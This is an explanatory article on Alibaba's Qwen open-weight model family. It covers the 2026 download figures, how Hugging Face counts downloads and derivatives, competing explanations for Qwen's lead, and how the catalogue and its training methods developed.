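# Alibaba's Qwen models: release breadth, cloud distribution and the 2026 download lead

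## The August 2026 announcement and the terms needed to read it

Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba lets anyone download most of them for free, run them on their own machines, modify them and build products with them. By late 2025, developers were downloading Qwen more than any other family of freely downloadable models, and new figures on the size of its lead came out in August 2026.

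On 14 August Hugging Face, the US company that runs the largest public site for sharing models, published its summer report on open models. The next day Bloomberg reported an emailed statement in which Alibaba said Qwen had passed three billion downloads worldwide. Alibaba also said it had openly released more than 460 models, and that other people had built more than 300,000 models from them. For comparison, the Bloomberg article, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026, republished by Fortune), cited Hugging Face figures of 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

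Much of the coverage that followed repeated this article. India's Business Standard ran the same text as *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026), and *Alibaba AI downloads pass three billion* (2026), in Malaysia's The Star, opens with nearly the same words. A few outlets drew directly on the Hugging Face report, including two technology news sites, TNW in *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* and eWeek in *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). China Daily also did, in an article reposted by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, as *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). These accounts are more useful because they include Hugging Face's own download count for Qwen, which Bloomberg's text omits.

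Rai gives two reasons for the lead. The first is the breadth of the family. Rai describes a cycle in which developers adopt the models and build new versions, which then attract more users. The second is Alibaba's cloud business, which distributes Qwen to enterprise customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa, a reach many rivals lack. Rai gives no figures for either reason. The first is a general remark about what a broad family can do, and for the second, Rai doesn't report how many cloud customers there are or how much they use.

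The only support comes from Hugging Face, which described Qwen as "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt. Rai also quotes its report as ranking Qwen among the largest foundations of open AI, and ties that phrase to download data. But in the longer passage that the analyst firm Constellation Research reproduces, Hugging Face was writing about models that people had built on Qwen, which is a different measure from downloads and arguably a better one for Rai's first reason.

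### Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen team

Alibaba Group, from Hangzhou in eastern China, grew through online shopping. Fortune's company profile, *Alibaba Group Holding*, describes AI as a core pillar of the group and cites a pledge to invest $53 billion over three years. Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud computing unit, rents out processing power, storage and software from its data centres to other organisations. *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* (Lahiri, 2026) treats Qwen as the unit's flagship family of models. The Qwen team is the group of researchers and engineers who build and publish the models.

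Alibaba first opened Qwen models to the public in 2023. It was the first major Chinese technology company to do so with a large language model of its own, according to China Daily (2026). By October 2025 Qwen had overtaken Llama, Meta's family of open models, in total downloads on Hugging Face, and by January 2026 the Qwen team put its own total there at 700 million. The August announcement therefore extended a lead that was already about ten months old. Alibaba, which made the announcement, has a commercial interest in how widely the models are used, because it gives them away and sells the computing on which customers can run them.

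### Open weights, sizes and copies

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers gradually. Anyone with the list and a short description of how the numbers fit together can run the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models on servers they control. Customers use such a closed model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers over the internet, and they pay according to the amount of text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so users can run the model offline, keep confidential data in house, retrain the model, and continue using it after the developer stops supporting it. The developer collects no fee and mostly does not find out what people do with the model.

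A company can download a Qwen model, or it can use the same model through an API and pay Alibaba Cloud to run it. This makes Rai's second reason less straightforward than it looks, because Alibaba could sell a great deal of Qwen through its cloud without adding to the download count.

Open source strictly requires more than open weights, although Alibaba and much of the press say that the company has "open-sourced" its models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A developer can use and modify such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

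The number of parameters sets roughly how much memory a model needs. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes. A Qwen model with 600 million parameters, written 0.6B, needs about 1.2 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters and needs about 54 gigabytes, more than a consumer graphics card usually holds. The biggest open models from Chinese laboratories are far larger. According to figures that CCPIT reposted, the largest one released each month in 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Many models of that size are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each piece of text. They need less computation than their size suggests, but all their parameters still have to fit in memory.

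A quantised version of a model stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware. At four bits per parameter instead of sixteen, the 27-billion-parameter model shrinks from 54 gigabytes to about 14, with some loss of quality. Many quantised versions come as GGUF files, which hold the parameters and their description in a single file. Hugging Face explains in *GGUF* that the memory saved makes it feasible to run large models on local devices.

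Release breadth, the first of Rai's two reasons, means publishing one model family in many sizes, many file formats and several modalities (text, images, audio, video) instead of a single flagship model. The 460 models in Alibaba's statement are the result of this policy.

### Derivatives, licences and the two sites

A derivative is a model that someone has made from another model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* distinguishes four ways of making one:

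- A fine-tune continues the training on new examples, which changes the parameters.
- An adapter leaves the original as it was and adds a small set of extra parameters.
- A merge combines two or more models.
- A quantised version is the same model at lower precision.

These kinds of derivative take very different amounts of work, and most Qwen derivatives are of the kind that takes little. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face's site, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives. About 70% of them (94,320) are adapters, which are small add-ons to a model, while 28,908 are fine-tunes and 9,564 are quantised versions. An adapter can be the core of a serious product or an afternoon's experiment, and either one adds one to the count of derivatives.

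A model's licence determines what people who download it may legally do with it. Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT. eWeek reports that almost none barred commercial use, though some recent large releases came with tighter terms. Qwen3.8-27B uses Apache 2.0. Under a restrictive licence, developers might need Alibaba's permission to publish altered copies, and there would presumably be far fewer public derivatives.

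Most of the statistics in this debate come from the Hugging Face Hub, the company's model-sharing site. It held more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Each model has its own repository, a folder with the model's files and a page describing them. Hugging Face's figures do not include ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site, whose users are mainly in China.

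### One developer's download

Suppose a developer at a delivery firm in Jakarta wants a model to sort customer complaints in Indonesian. She picks the 0.6B Qwen model because it will run on the computer she already has.

Her script requests the model from the Hub. A repository can contain many files, and counting each one would turn a single download into dozens, so Hugging Face counts only requests for certain files, by default config.json, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Her first request adds one download to Qwen's total.

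The next morning she runs the script again. The model is already on her disk, but software of this kind commonly checks with the Hub whether the saved copy is still current. It does this with a HEAD request, which asks for details about a file without fetching it. Hugging Face also counts HEAD requests, so Qwen may gain a second download even though the parameters were not sent again. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* states in its guide to download data for publishers that the figures are not deduplicated by user. After a week of testing she might account for twenty downloads, or several hundred if she uses a rented server that starts empty and fetches the model again for every test.

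She then puts Qwen to real use by training an adapter on ten thousand old complaints, a step that no public statistic counts.

She publishes the adapter in its own repository and enters the name of the Qwen model she started from in the description's base_model field. The Hub uses this field to list her work under Qwen, and the number of Qwen derivatives rises by one. If she had left the field blank, a count that relied on it would have missed her adapter. If she also merges the adapter into a full copy of the model and publishes that, along with a GGUF version of the copy, her project has produced three derivatives. The GGUF version names her merged model as its base, not Alibaba's, so whether it counts towards Qwen depends on whether the count includes derivatives of derivatives.

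Other people now download her adapter, and those downloads go to her repository. But the adapter doesn't work without the model it modifies, so her users also need the original Qwen files, and many will request them from Alibaba's repository. This is a small-scale example of Rai's self-feeding process, in which a derivative brings new downloads to the model it is based on. Her full copy doesn't have this effect because it contains everything a user needs.

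Her firm uses the model to sort complaints from fifty thousand customers. This does not change the download count if the server loads the files from the firm's own disk and never contacts the Hub. A colleague in the Shanghai office gets the same Qwen model from ModelScope, which adds nothing to Hugging Face's figures but should add to any total that covers all platforms. Another colleague pays Alibaba Cloud for API access instead of downloading the model. Only this last use earns Alibaba money, and neither site counts it as a download.

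The August headlines compare figures from two such counts. Alibaba supplied the figures of three billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives for Qwen. Hugging Face supplied the 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, which cover only its own Hub in 2026. On that same basis, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads and 151,448 derivatives for Qwen. At the end of November, 凤凰网 gave the number of derivatives as just over 170,000. Sources also differ on the period covered by Alibaba's download figure. Rai reports that the three billion downloads accumulated over the previous six months, while eWeek and CCPIT present the figure as a cumulative total across all platforms. Qwen comes first on either count, but the headline figures may not measure the same thing.

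## Three explanations of Qwen's download lead

Hugging Face counted about five times as many downloads for Qwen in 2026 as for Google's models, and nine times as many as for Meta's. Some analysts attribute this lead to the range of models that Alibaba releases, and others to its cloud business. Researchers who work closely with the data warn that Hugging Face's counting method may explain part of the gap. Several writers hold more than one of these views.

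### Breadth

In its August report, Hugging Face gave three reasons why developers build on Qwen more than on any other family, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026): steady releases, coverage of many sizes, and the Apache 2.0 licence. The analyst firm theCUBE Research, in *State of Open Models in 2026*, gives nearly the same list and builds an argument on it, which runs roughly as follows:

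1. Developers need a model that fits their task and hardware, so a family with many sizes suits more of them than a single flagship does.
2. A developer who starts with a small Qwen model on a laptop can later move to a large one on a server without leaving the family.
3. Permissive licences let these developers publish what they make, including fine-tunes, quantised versions and tools.
4. Their work makes Qwen easier for the next developer to use, and some of those newcomers publish work of their own.
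5. A broad family therefore keeps gaining users between launches and becomes the one that developers try first.

theCUBE Research contrasts Qwen with Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai, Chinese developers that concentrate on very large models. A large model can dominate discussion for a few weeks without becoming part of anyone's product. By the firm's figures, Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot during the first seven months of 2026, despite the attention that Moonshot's models received.

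As evidence, Hugging Face reports 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through those seven months, in a passage that Constellation Research reproduces. It concludes that individual launches alone don't drive adoption. That seems right, and it supports the idea that Qwen has become a habit. But it doesn't show how the habit formed, since developers might also keep returning to Qwen because its models are better.

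Crediting the number of models is also problematic because downloads are concentrated in a few of them. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most downloaded models on the Hub, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, so most of Alibaba's 460 models may add very little. A defender of breadth could answer that nobody knows in advance which size will catch on, so publishing many models gives a company more chances of a hit.

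### Cloud reach

Many companies would rather rent computers to run a free model than buy and maintain their own. Alibaba rents out computers in markets where many rival model makers have no data centres, so it can provide a working service to companies interested in Qwen. The income gives Alibaba a reason to keep releasing models for free. Rai makes a shorter version of this argument.

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, presented much of this argument at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2026. According to Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he divided the companies that release open models into two types. Companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from them directly. "Full-stack" companies, in which he included Alibaba and Google, also own cloud infrastructure and applications, so they can give the model away and charge for something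 else. Tsai said Alibaba was already making money from people who train, develop and run their models on its infrastructure.

In a September 2025 keynote covered in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called large models the next operating system and a "Super AI Cloud" the next computer. In this analogy, Alibaba is giving away the operating system and renting out the computer. Wu told investors in 2026 that "AI + Cloud" was one of the group's two strategic priorities, according to Alibaba Cloud.

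Other executives have given reasons without mentioning sales. In China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Zhou Jingren, the cloud unit's chief technology officer, talked about helping developers and companies of all sizes to use AI and stimulating the open-source community. Ye Jieping, a vice-president, said that opening Qwen models of every size and modality had broken down technical barriers between open and closed AI. These reasons are compatible with Tsai's, since more Qwen developers also means more possible cloud customers.

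But Tsai claims that open models bring customers to the cloud, while Rai claims that the cloud brings users to the models. Only Rai's claim would directly explain a lead in downloads. Tsai's helps indirectly, by explaining why Alibaba can afford to publish so much.

Google fits neither explanation well. It sells cloud services around the world and releases open models, yet it had about a fifth as many downloads as Qwen, so owning a cloud isn't enough to produce a lead like Qwen's. Cloud reach explains Alibaba's advantage over specialist developers such as Moonshot better than it explains the lead over Google.

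### Measurement

In *The ATOM Report*, a study of about 1,500 open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) warn that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate download totals, particularly for small models. They say a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and automated tests load it more often. Programmers may also use a small model to test software meant for larger models with the same internal design, which adds to the small model's downloads.

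Inflation distorts the comparison between companies only if it affects some more than others. The argument therefore also depends on small models making up a larger share of Qwen's downloads than of its rivals'. Suppose two model families have 1,000 users each. Each user of the first runs a small model that their software requests 40 times a month, while each user of the second runs a large model requested four times a month. The first family then has ten times as many downloads with the same number of users.

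This weakens theCUBE Research's comparison with Moonshot, which, according to The AI Wire, publishes almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. If small models routinely get 10 to 50 times as many downloads as very large ones, model size alone could explain much of Qwen's 55-fold lead, whether or not a broad model family attracts loyal developers.

Qwen's lead over Google is harder to attribute to repeated requests alone. They would have to inflate Qwen's figure about five times as much as Google's, and Google has popular small models too. Neither Hugging Face nor Lambert and Brand claim that repeated requests explain the entire lead. Hugging Face cautions only that its data leave out API use, private deployments and market share. Lambert and Brand add that the count can also understate a model's popularity, because it misses the use of stored copies.

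Lambert and Brand conclude that the download figures, though imperfect, correlate strongly with all the other usage data available. They mainly check the figures against data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies and records how much text each model processes. Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months.

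That supports a Chinese lead more than a Qwen lead. In January 2026 DeepSeek had the largest share on OpenRouter, at 31.1%, followed by Xiaomi at 27.2%. In July, 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that Chinese organisations had made all six of the most popular models on the service, and named Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu but not Alibaba.

OpenRouter's data are also biased, though, and may undercount Qwen. Lambert and Brand had data only for the ten most used open models each month, and Qwen's users are probably spread across many models. The data also exclude small models that people run on their own laptops. They therefore can't be used to measure how widely people use Qwen, but they are a reason not to treat a fivefold lead in downloads as a fivefold lead in use.

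### Where the explanations are compatible

All three explanations could be true. Breadth would explain why developers choose Qwen, cloud income would explain why Alibaba can keep publishing models for free, and repeated requests would explain why the lead looks bigger than it is. The effects of breadth and repeated requests are especially hard to separate, because each popular small model Alibaba adds brings in both new users and new automated traffic.

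theCUBE Research combines all three to some extent. It argues for breadth, says that companies can use open weights to create demand for cloud services, and advises them to measure derivatives and integrations as well as downloads. The disagreements begin when someone names a main cause, or treats the download figures as a measure of influence.

### What the explanations disagree about

theCUBE Research takes the steady downloading of small, older models as a sign that companies have built them into products. The same traffic could also come from test scripts, and the download count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

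A count of distinct users would be much more informative. AI World, a website that covers open models, notes that some people may repeat downloads to raise a model's numbers, and points to research that counts each user once. If Qwen were still about five times ahead of Google on that basis, measurement would explain little of the lead, but if the two were nearly level, release breadth and cloud distribution would explain little of it.

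Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a newsletter post from early 2026, argues that people adopt Chinese open models mainly because these models are the smartest available, and that sizes and licences are secondary. Lambert and Brand similarly suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users pick the best model by default.

This is a good explanation of why Chinese models as a group overtook American ones, but it fits Qwen less well. Lambert and Brand credit DeepSeek's V3 with putting China ahead in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Qwen's most popular models are much smaller than V3, so the explanation depends on whether they are the best for their size. Lambert and Brand also attribute the earlier success of Meta's Llama 3 partly to its licence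 and range of sizes, which is similar to the argument that breadth explains Qwen's lead.

Their Relative Adoption Metric offers a way to test this. It divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model in the same size class at the same age:

RAM = downloads of the model ÷ downloads of the tenth-placed model

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that mark. If Qwen models scored well only where they also led on quality tests, that would support the quality explanation. If they scored well even where a rival of the same size was better, that would suggest developers choose Qwen by default, which would fit the breadth argument. But Qwen models hold seven of the top ten places between one and five billion parameters, so a new one there competes largely with its predecessors, which complicates the comparison.

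**Whether cloud sales and downloads are linked.** Alibaba's cloud can serve Qwen without adding downloads, and some people download models to avoid depending on a supplier. 龙 quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that technology companies don't want to hand core abilities to an API they can't control. Hugging Face benefits if people agree, but the motive is real. A company that wants this control might still rent servers from Alibaba and run its own copy of Qwen there, which is the kind of business Tsai describes.

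One test of Rai's explanation would be to compare Qwen's share of downloads in countries before and after Alibaba opens a cloud region there. If the share rose faster than in similar countries without a region, the explanation would gain support. If it rose just as fast everywhere, the cloud would seem irrelevant to the download lead, even if it mattered a great deal to Alibaba's income.

**Whether the models bring in revenue.** KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* says the open-source push "has already translated into revenue", and Constellation Research's *Alibaba Cloud Q4 growth strong as Qwen, AI workloads extend reach* lists Qwen among the factors helping the cloud unit. Both cite growth in Alibaba's cloud and AI revenue, but a customer who rents processors for an unrelated model would presumably add to that revenue too.

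Figures on how customers came to Alibaba's cloud would be better evidence. Tsai's case would be strong if many new customers had started with a free Qwen model and then paid to run it there. If most of the revenue came from closed models or from customers with no interest in Qwen, the free releases would look more like a subsidy, which Alibaba could withdraw. The measurement argument doesn't depend on these figures.

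Interconnects expected Qwen's advantage to take a year or more to unwind, and Llama's history partly supports this. Llama was still the most downloaded Western family at the end of 2025, although Meta had stopped updating it. But it had led all families early that year and lost first place to Qwen by September. Downloads can evidently continue long after developers start choosing other models for new projects, so Qwen's share of new derivatives should give an earlier warning of a decline than its download total.

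If breadth is the main cause, Qwen should keep its lead as long as Alibaba continues to publish good small and medium models, even if its flagship is closed. If cloud income sustains the releases, Alibaba may publish fewer open models once closed ones sell better. If automated requests make up much of the lead, it could shrink suddenly because a popular testing tool switched to another company's small model, with no change in what people use.

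## How the Qwen catalogue grew to more than 460 models

Alibaba's first open release, in August 2023, was two models of the same size. Three years later, the company counted more than 460 models. New sizes and modalities explain some of the growth, but Alibaba also publishes many sizes in several versions, each counted separately.

### The first models, 2023 and 2024

Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen, a closed competitor to GPT-4, in April 2023. On 3 August its cloud unit published two smaller, related models with seven billion parameters each. Qwen-7B is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Qwen-7B-Chat is the same model after further training on instructions and conversations. Organisations with fewer than 100 million monthly active users could use both for free, TechNode (2023) reported, while larger companies needed a licence from Alibaba, according to The Decoder. Few companies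 are that large, but they include Alibaba's main rivals in China.

Alibaba was also helping to distribute models from Meta, its biggest open competitor. In July it had agreed to offer Llama 2 in China through its cloud (Fortune, 2023). On 25 August it released more open models, built on Qwen-7B, that could read images as well as text.

Alibaba released versions with 14 billion parameters in September 2023. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), published that month, also described models for code and mathematics. Alibaba built all of these from a small number of base models, and it has mostly kept to this pattern. It trains a base model in each size, then adapts it for conversation, code, mathematics or images.

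Qwen2 followed in mid-2024. Its models ranged from 0.5B to 72B parameters, included a mixture-of-experts model and handled about 30 languages, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). The smallest model needs about one gigabyte of memory and fits on a phone, while the largest needs about 144 gigabytes and a server with more than one graphics processor.

### Qwen2.5, September 2024

On 19 September 2024 Alibaba Cloud announced more than 100 Qwen2.5 models. The text models came in seven sizes: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. The return of the 14B and 32B sizes, which Qwen2 had lacked, filled a wide gap for people with one good graphics card. A 32B model at four bits per parameter takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer card.

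The release also included models for coding and mathematics. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 5.5 trillion tokens of code-related data (a token is a word or part of one), and Qwen2.5-Math could solve problems in both Chinese and English. Alibaba also made Qwen2-VL-72B, the largest of its existing vision models, openly available at the same time. It offered two text models, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, only through its paid API.

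Licences varied by model size. Alibaba Cloud used Apache 2.0 for all the open Qwen2.5 models except the 3B and 72B versions. *Alibaba’s Answer to DeepSeek* reports that the vision models that followed, Qwen2.5-VL, came in three sizes, each with a different licence. The 7B model used Apache 2.0, but the 3B model was free only for non-commercial use, so a company with a product built on the 7B model couldn't legally sell a smaller version built on the 3B. theCUBE Research's argument that developers can move between sizes without leaving the family therefore held only partly for this generation.

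### Qwen3, April 2025

Qwen3 removed that obstacle by putting every model under Apache 2.0. Of its eight sizes, six were dense models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B), which use all their parameters for every token. The other two, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, were mixture-of-experts models. The number after the A is how many billion parameters are active for each token, so the flagship uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time.

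For someone choosing a model, the biggest change in Qwen3 was probably that one model offered two modes. In thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In non-thinking mode, it answers directly, which is faster and cheaper. Previously, users had to switch between an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and a separate reasoning model, QwQ. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the 8B model scored 67.3 in thinking mode and 20.9 in non-thinking mode on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Users could also limit how long the model reasoned.

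Qwen3 also increased the number of supported languages from 29 to 119 and offered better performance for the same memory. In the Qwen team's own tests, the 4B base model performed about as well as the previous generation's 7B model, and the 14B model about as well as the previous 32B model.

Within months Alibaba separated the two modes again. Its July 2025 updates, which have 2507 in their names, came in distinct Instruct and Thinking versions, so what had been one model now counted as two. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, for example, has no switch between modes. Alibaba may have split them partly because of a drop in performance that the Qwen team had already measured. After the team merged the modes in the 32B model and trained it on a wider range of tasks, its thinking-mode score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on the 2024 AIME and from 68.4 to 65.7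 on a coding test. The team had accepted this loss in exchange for versatility.

Alibaba added two other series to the Qwen3 generation. Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, had 80 billion parameters but used only three billion per token. Qwen3-VL added vision, again in Instruct and Thinking versions.

### Qwen3.5 and the releases since

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 over two weeks in early 2026, starting with the largest model. Qwen's release notes list 397B-A17B on 16 February; 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B on 24 February; and 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B on 2 March. The largest model takes up 807 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.5*), so very few individuals could run it. The 0.8B model needs less than two gigabytes.

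All eight models accept images as input, according to *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*, so someone who needed both text and vision no longer had to choose between two series. Alibaba also promoted the ability to summarise videos of up to two hours and to turn a hand-drawn sketch of a screen into working code. The Decoder reports that the largest model uses the Apache 2.0 licence, and VentureBeat reports the same for three of the medium models. A fourth, Qwen3.5-Flash, appeared to be available only through Alibaba Cloud's API, according to VentureBeat.

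In August 2026 Alibaba open-sourced Qwen3.8. The flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, too many for almost anyone without a data centre to run. The 27B version came out on 14 August under Apache 2.0. In *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 expects the 27B version to become a main choice for people running models on their own machines. The site says it outperforms the previous generation's Qwen3.7-Plus overall and runs smoothly on a consumer graphics card when quantised.

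### The running total, and whether it includes Wan

Alibaba reported more than 300 open models in autumn 2025, nearly 400 in January 2026 and more than 460 in August 2026. It added at least 60 between January and August. Qwen3.5 came in only eight sizes, so most of the additions must be further versions of those sizes or models from other series.

One such series might be Wan, Alibaba's family of video models, some of which also have open weights. Accounts differ on whether the August total covers only Qwen models. Rai credits all 460 models to Qwen, as does Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, which cites the Qwen team as saying that Alibaba had opened the models "through the Qwen family". Taken literally, that excludes Wan. But 华尔街见闻 credits the 460 models to Alibaba, and only the downloads and derivatives to Qwen, so its total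 could include Wan and any other models the company has published.

In September 2024 Alibaba Cloud announced a new text-to-video model alongside its 100 Qwen2.5 models, rather than as one of them. This slightly favours the narrower reading for 2026, though Alibaba could easily have changed the definition when adding up its open models for a press statement. It's safer to treat 460 as Alibaba's total than as an exact count of Qwen models.

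### What counts as one model

A count of models is in practice mostly a count of repositories on the Hub, and one model size can have several repositories. The developer may publish a base model for people who want to do their own training, an instruction-tuned version that is ready to use, and a reasoning version for harder problems. It may then publish each again at lower precision.

Alibaba (2024) counted this way when it announced Qwen2.5. Its total of more than 100 included base models, instruction-tuned models and quantised copies "of various precision levels and methods". Seven sizes in base and instruction-tuned versions make 14 models. If each instruction-tuned version also came in four quantised formats, there would be 28 more, or 42 in all. Adding the models for code, mathematics, vision and audio could easily bring the total to 100.

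Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 family. They track only models that produce text, so their data leave out Alibaba's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. Published model names and Alibaba's technical reports make it possible to reconstruct nearly half of the 66 before counting any quantised copies:

| Group | Sizes and versions | Models |
|---|---|---|
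| Original Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | 8 |
| Base versions | The same sizes, if Alibaba published all of them | up to 8 |
| July 2025 updates | 4B Instruct, 4B Thinking, 30B-A3B Thinking, 235B-A22B Instruct | 4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80B-A3B Instruct and Thinking | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B, 8B and 235B-A22B, each in Instruct and Thinking versions | 8 |

These come to at most 30. Of them, 22 are ready-to-use models rather than base versions, and one quantised copy of each would raise the total to 52. Lambert and Brand's list of popular models includes one such copy, the July 2025 update of the 235B model at eight bits per parameter. Extra quantised formats, and sizes and code models that the table omits, could plausibly account for the other 14.

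The 66 models probably derive from about nine separately pretrained networks: the eight original sizes and Qwen3-Next. A developer who wants a text model for a laptop chooses among three or four of these. The other versions are still useful, because a ready-made quantised copy saves that developer from making one. But they add a different kind of breadth from a new size or modality, and both kinds are counted equally in the figure of 460.

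The count also depends on how Alibaba designs its models. Alibaba doubled the number of versions when it separated the thinking and non-thinking modes. Building vision into every Qwen3.5 model removed much of the need for a separate vision series, so a family can become more capable while its model count grows more slowly.

### How Alibaba can afford so many sizes

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and work through problems. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba shares much of the work of both phases across the family.

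All eight Qwen3 sizes share a vocabulary, nearly the same internal design and the same training data of about 36 trillion tokens, so Alibaba had to collect and clean the text only once. It used older Qwen models for part of this work. Qwen2.5-VL extracted text from a large collection of PDF-style documents and Qwen2.5 cleaned it up, which added trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder helped generate synthetic textbooks, questions with answers, and code. The specialised models in one generation made training material for the next, which gives Alibaba a reason to develop them even if few people download them.

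Each size still has to go through pretraining. As a rule of thumb, the computation required is proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. With the same data, the 0.6B model would have needed less than 3% as much computation as the flagship, which has 22 billion active parameters. The six smaller models have about 31 billion active parameters in total, compared with 54 billion for the 32B model and the flagship together. By this estimate, pretraining the smaller six took a little over half as much computation as pretraining the largest two.

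The bigger saving per model comes in post-training. The 32B model and the flagship went through four stages:

1. The team trained them on worked examples of long reasoning.
2. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on 3,995 problems with answers that a program could check.
3. It trained the models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, so that one model could work in both modes.
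4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions and using software tools.

Instead of repeating this process for the six smaller models, the team trained them from the two large ones through a method called distillation. First, the team trained each small model on answers that the large models had generated. Then the small model generated its own answers, and the team adjusted it so that, at each token, the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens moved closer to those a large model gave. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that the smaller models acquired both the thinking and the non-thinking mode in this way.

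The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence adds up a term for every possible next token x and equals zero when P and Q are identical. For example, the small model, P, might give two answers to a sum, 12 and 14, a probability of 50% each, while the large model, Q, gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.51, using natural logarithms. If training moves the small model to 80% and 20%, it falls to about 0.04. In reinforcement learning of the kind used in the second stage, a model typically learns only whether a whole answer was right, and the answer may be thousands of tokens long. Distillation corrects the model at every token, so it has much more to learn from in each attempt.

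The Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with a second round of distillation on the same 8B model, which scored 55.0 on the 2024 AIME after the first round. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). The second round of distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many. The team also checked whether the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. On this measure, reinforcement learning left the score at 90.0, while distillation raised it to 93.3, which suggests that distillation taught the model to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

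This experiment covered only mathematics and code, and the GPU hours don't include those spent creating the large model. Distillation takes little computing time only if a laboratory already has a strong large model. Alibaba does, and it used the method again for its small vision models, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Quantised copies take even less computing time, since making one usually requires a conversion and some checks instead of a new training run.

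Google and other large laboratories could do the same. Low costs therefore help explain how Alibaba can publish so many sizes, but not why it publishes more than a competitor with at least as much computing power. The difference looks more like a strategic decision of the kind Joe Tsai described in Dubai.

### Launch support in developer tools

Most developers use one of a handful of programs to load and run published models. Ollama and LM Studio are designed mainly for people running models on their own computers, while vLLM and SGLang are for servers that answer many requests at once. If a program doesn't support a model's internal design, its users can't run that model until someone adds the necessary code.

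Alibaba Cloud's launch post for Qwen2.5 included instructions for running the model. A developer could start a vLLM server with one line, `vllm serve Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct`. The server accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so software written for OpenAI's models could switch to Qwen with few changes. Qwen2.5 also worked at launch with the features in vLLM and Ollama that let a model call other software, such as a search engine or a calendar.

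This support is more valuable because Qwen models come in many sizes. The sizes in a generation share most of their design, so code that runs one generally needs little change to run the others. A developer who finds the 7B model too slow can change the command to use the 1.5B model and try again a few minutes later. Switching to another company's model might mean changing the prompt format and settings, and perhaps waiting for support.

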